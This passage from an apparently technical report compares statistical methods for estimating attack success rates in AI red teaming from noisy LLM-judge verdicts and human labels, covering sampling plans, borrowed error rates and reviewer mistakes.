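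The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, so it magnifies any error in α without limit as J approaches zero. The tuned method's weight approaches zero with J, so its estimate comes to depend on the human labels alone. The number of labels that two-phase sampling needs also approaches 475, but only if the team adjusts the split between flagged and passed responses. At 20% recall, labelling equal numbers of each would take about 700 labels.

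The Rogan–Gladen estimate has variance π(1 − π)(1 − ρ²)/(ρ²m), so it is more precise than plain human labelling only if ρ² is above one half. This is hard to achieve when successful attacks are rare. With π = 0.05 and 85% recall, the judge's false-positive rate would have to be below about 2.8%. Plain prediction-powered inference is more precise than human labelling only if the ideal λ is above one half, which roughly means that the judge has to be wrong less often than attacks succeed.

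A correction can also be worse than the raw rate. If the true rate is 40%, the example judge's raw rate is already right, so a correction only adds noise. Even a rough correction is usually an improvement when the true rate is 5%, because the raw rate is then off by 8.75 points.

Which improvement to a judge saves the most labels also depends on the method. Under Rogan–Gladen, halving the false-positive rate cuts the labels needed from 1,633 to 805, while raising recall from 85% to 95% cuts them only to 1,216. In two-phase sampling, the same increase in recall helps more, cutting the labels from 206 to 129, while halving the false-positive rate cuts them only to 162. This is because people can identify false flags quickly but have to read many passed responses to find one miss.

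### Tests with real labels

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when people label a large random sample and the judge is better than chance, tuned prediction-powered inference has the smallest possible variance, followed by the plain version and then Rogan–Gladen. In simulations with 2,000 items and 20 to 200 labels, the tuned method's confidence intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the plain version's. With a judge that was right 60% of the time (J = 0.2), Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

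They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, they revealed a random tenth of the votes and used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 to judge the rest. J was between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals for one model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned method, 0.35 to 0.44 with the plain one and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, which rules out little of the possible range from 0 to 1. Uncorrected verdicts did worst, and in some cases their intervals never contained the true rate in 1,000 repetitions.

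Chen and colleagues did not compare these methods with human labels alone. With 41 to 49 votes, the ordinary formula gives a 90% interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so using these judges does not seem to have narrowed the interval, even with the best method.

Feng, Shen and colleagues found much the same ranking of methods when they tested whether a failure rate was below a limit. Prediction-powered tests were usually more likely to pass a good model than tests based on estimated error rates. A test given the judge's exact error rates did better than both, which suggests that estimating those rates makes the second kind of test weaker.

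Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no, so testers can sort responses into more than two groups. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on three sets of human preferences and on answers from 19 question-answering systems, which people had checked against the cited evidence. They sorted each pool into ten groups by score and labelled about a quarter of each group. After this grouping, even the best linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the scores.

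Unequal sampling made a bigger difference. Liu and colleagues used the judge's confidence to decide which groups needed fewer labels. This reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, by up to 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for another. In that system's top-scoring group, the judge gave a probability of almost 100% that the evidence supported the answers, but people found that it supported only 77% of them. The rule had cut the group's labels from 25 to five. When the researchers made the judge's probabilities more extreme, the error rose in 26 of 27 tests.

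They recommend starting with the same sampling rate in every group. In red teaming, this gives up the reduction from 368 labels to 206, but it never does much worse than ignoring the judge. A team can shift more of its labeling to flagged responses once human labels, rather than the judge's confidence, show that misses are rare.

### Labels from another model or an earlier attack

Rogan–Gladen is attractive mainly because a team can measure α and β once and reuse them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing them can go badly wrong. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered multiple-choice questions. A judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. On biology questions, Gemma was correct 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, but the judge was much worse at assessing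 Gemma's reasoning, with a J of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen's.

With the judge's error rates measured on Qwen, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma's accuracy at 24%, or 33 points below Qwen's (95% interval 19 to 49 points). Gemma was actually 4.8 points better. When the error rates were measured on Gemma, the interval included the true difference, but it ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. The tuned method, with labels for both models, correctly ranked Gemma higher but estimated its lead at 15 points, with an interval that narrowly excluded the true 4.8.

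Fiedler suggests comparing J across models before sharing error rates, and not sharing them if the difference is clearly not zero. The shared correction can still be wrong when models pass this check. On mathematics questions, the difference in J could have been due to chance and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

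In this report's notation, Fiedler's formula for the bias from borrowed error rates is

bias = [(1 − π)(α − α′) − π(β − β′)]/J′

where α′, β′ and J′ belong to the borrowed labels. In the running example, borrowing a false-positive rate of 7% when the real one is 10% gives an estimate of 8.7%, and borrowing 13% gives 1.0%. A recall that is wrong by 15 points does less harm than either. Borrowing 70% instead of 85% gives 6.25%.

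Attacks change within a campaign too, so a team's own labels can go out of date. The next table shows what each method would report if the team reused its old labels and collected only new verdicts:

| Change since the labelling | True rate | Rogan–Gladen | Plain prediction-powered | Tuned, or old group rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeed twice as often, same α and β | 10% | 10% | 8.75% | 6.1% |
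| α falls from 10% to 5%, same success rate | 5% | −1.3% | 0.25% | 3.6% |

Rogan–Gladen corrects perfectly for a change in the success rate alone, but it does worst of the methods when the judge's error rates change. The other methods are wrong in both cases because they assume that the labelled attempts are a random sample of the ones being estimated. A real change of attack will probably change both the success rate and the error rates, so the team needs new labels whichever method it uses.

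### Error rates known only within bounds

A team may have good reason to think α is between 8% and 12% and β between 10% and 20%. With an observed rate of 13.75% and no new labels, these bounds put the true rate between 2.2% and 8.0%. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about α.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines such bounds with human labels. The method finds the values of π, α and β that make all the data most probable, including both the labelled responses and those with only a verdict. Without bounds, its estimates are as precise in large samples as those from tuned prediction-powered inference. Adding bounds limits the search to values of α and β within them, so a few unlucky labels cannot push the estimates to implausible values.

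If the team knew α and β exactly, its 2,000 verdicts would be as informative as 451 human labels, and it would need only about 24 more. But the bounds have to be right. If the team fixed α at 11% when it was 10%, its estimate would be about 1.2 points too low. A one-point mistake about recall would move the estimate by less than a tenth of a point. Shen and colleagues show that, in general, when failures are rare, mistakes about the false-positive rate affect the estimate much more than mistakes about recall, and collecting more data does not remove the bias.

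Their theory covers only fixed values of α and β, but in practice they calculate the bounds from the same human labels as the estimate, using intervals with a 75% probability of containing the true error rate. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly as much as adding 10% more labels would. Using separate error rates for responses on which the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. These gains are useful but much smaller than the gain from labelling flagged and passed responses at different rates.

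### Planning the labels

The 206 labels estimate the success rate of one attack on one target. A team comparing five attacks on four targets has 20 combinations and would need about 4,100 labels to estimate each rate with a standard error of one point. Accepting a standard error of two points would cut this to about 1,040 labels, but the team could then reliably detect only differences of about eight points or more between two combinations. If the team wants only the average over all 20, ten or eleven labels per combination are enough.

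Pooling the labels to get one α and one β for all 20 combinations would take fewer labels, but pooling is what made Fiedler's comparison go wrong. Kim considers a milder option, sampling at different rates depending on how reliable the judge is. In one example with 1,000 items, half come from a category where scores predict human ratings well (ρ² = 0.8) and half from one where they do so poorly (ρ² = 0.3). The best plan takes 94 labels, 33 from the first half and 61 from the second, while a careless plan takes 195 for the same precision. But compared with uniform sampling, the saving is at most about 13% in Kim's examples, which assume that labels vary equally in both categories. Flagged and passed responses differ far more than these categories do, which is why separating them saves so much.

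Dividing the passed responses into groups can also reduce the number of labels needed. Zhang and colleagues found that the judge of the coffee-ordering agent did better on problems visible in a single turn, such as a reply in the wrong language, than on those that emerged over several turns, such as a wrong shopping cart. Suppose all of the example judge's misses are in the longest fifth of the conversations it passed. A team that knew this could reach the same precision with about 97 labels, though it would still have to label some of the shorter conversations to check that they contained no misses.

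*Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, audited its two judges by sampling equal numbers of judged successes and judged failures. People agreed with 94% of one judge's verdicts and 98% of the other's. Every error was a false positive, so all the errors fell in the half of each sample that the judge had marked as successes. Precision was therefore about 88% for the first judge and about 96% for the second. The study warns that finding no missed successes in a sample doesn't mean there are none.

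How often to relabel is harder to say. A change in the judged rate may come from the target, the attack or the judge, particularly if the judge is a commercial model that its provider can update. Rerunning the current judge on old labelled responses will show whether it has changed, and requires no new human labels. This check won't show whether the judge is accurate on new kinds of response, so the team also needs to label a small new sample whenever the attack method or the target changes. For a campaign that adapts continuously, labelling a fixed share of every few hundred attempts is safer than labelling one large sample at the start.

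Continuously directing human labels to the most uncertain responses may not help much. *Who Drifted* (2026) cites a proof by Sfyraki and Wang that, for prediction-powered estimates of an average, this is no better in the long run than a fixed budget. Liu and colleagues found that using a pilot to choose later samples, then including the pilot in the estimate, could make confidence intervals too narrow. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

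### When the human labels are wrong

Everything so far assumes that human labels are correct. If reviewers mislabel 1% of failures as successes, the estimated rate rises by 0.95 percentage points, nearly as much as the team's target standard error. No method in this section removes that error, and collecting more labels only makes the wrong estimate more precise. In the two-phase plan, reviewer error would produce about one false success among the 115 passed responses, as many as the real successes the team expects to find there.

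FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests how well commercial models resist misuse, found such errors when it validated its judge (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). People who had seen neither verdict relabelled 84 responses on which the judge and the original human label disagreed. The new labels matched the judge's verdict on 16 of its 74 apparent misses and two of its ten apparent false alarms, so more than a fifth of its apparent errors were human ones. Rechecking only disagreements can raise the judge's measured accuracy but never lower it, because it misses cases where the judge and the first reviewer made the same mistake.

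Reviewers' error rates can also depend on how common successes are in the sample. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment in which people looked for a rare kind of image. When the researchers raised its share among the reference images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cases and raised more false alarms. In the running example, successes make up 5% of a random sample, about 14% of the two-phase sample and 31% of the flagged responses. Reviewers who see only flagged responses may therefore label responses as successes more readily than reviewers of a random sample. Mixing flagged and unflagged responses and hiding the judge's verdicts at least ensures that both groups are reviewed in the same way.

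A second human review is most useful for successes found among responses the judge passed, because each one moves the estimate by 0.75 points, compared with 0.15 points for a success among responses the judge flagged. A second reviewer who sees only apparent successes can remove false ones but can't find any that the first reviewer missed, so the second reviewer should also see some responses that the first called failures.

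Most disagreements between the two annotators of the coffee-ordering agent came from missed defects, but reviewers can also disagree because they apply different standards. Chouldechova and colleagues point to harms such as stereotyping and hate speech, where people can reasonably disagree about what counts, and argue that a judge's accuracy is meaningless without a clear criterion. A team could report a separate success rate for each defensible criterion. If a strict criterion gives 3% and a broad one 9%, a standard error of one percentage point describes only the uncertainty within each criterion, and labeling more responses won't remove the six-point difference between them.
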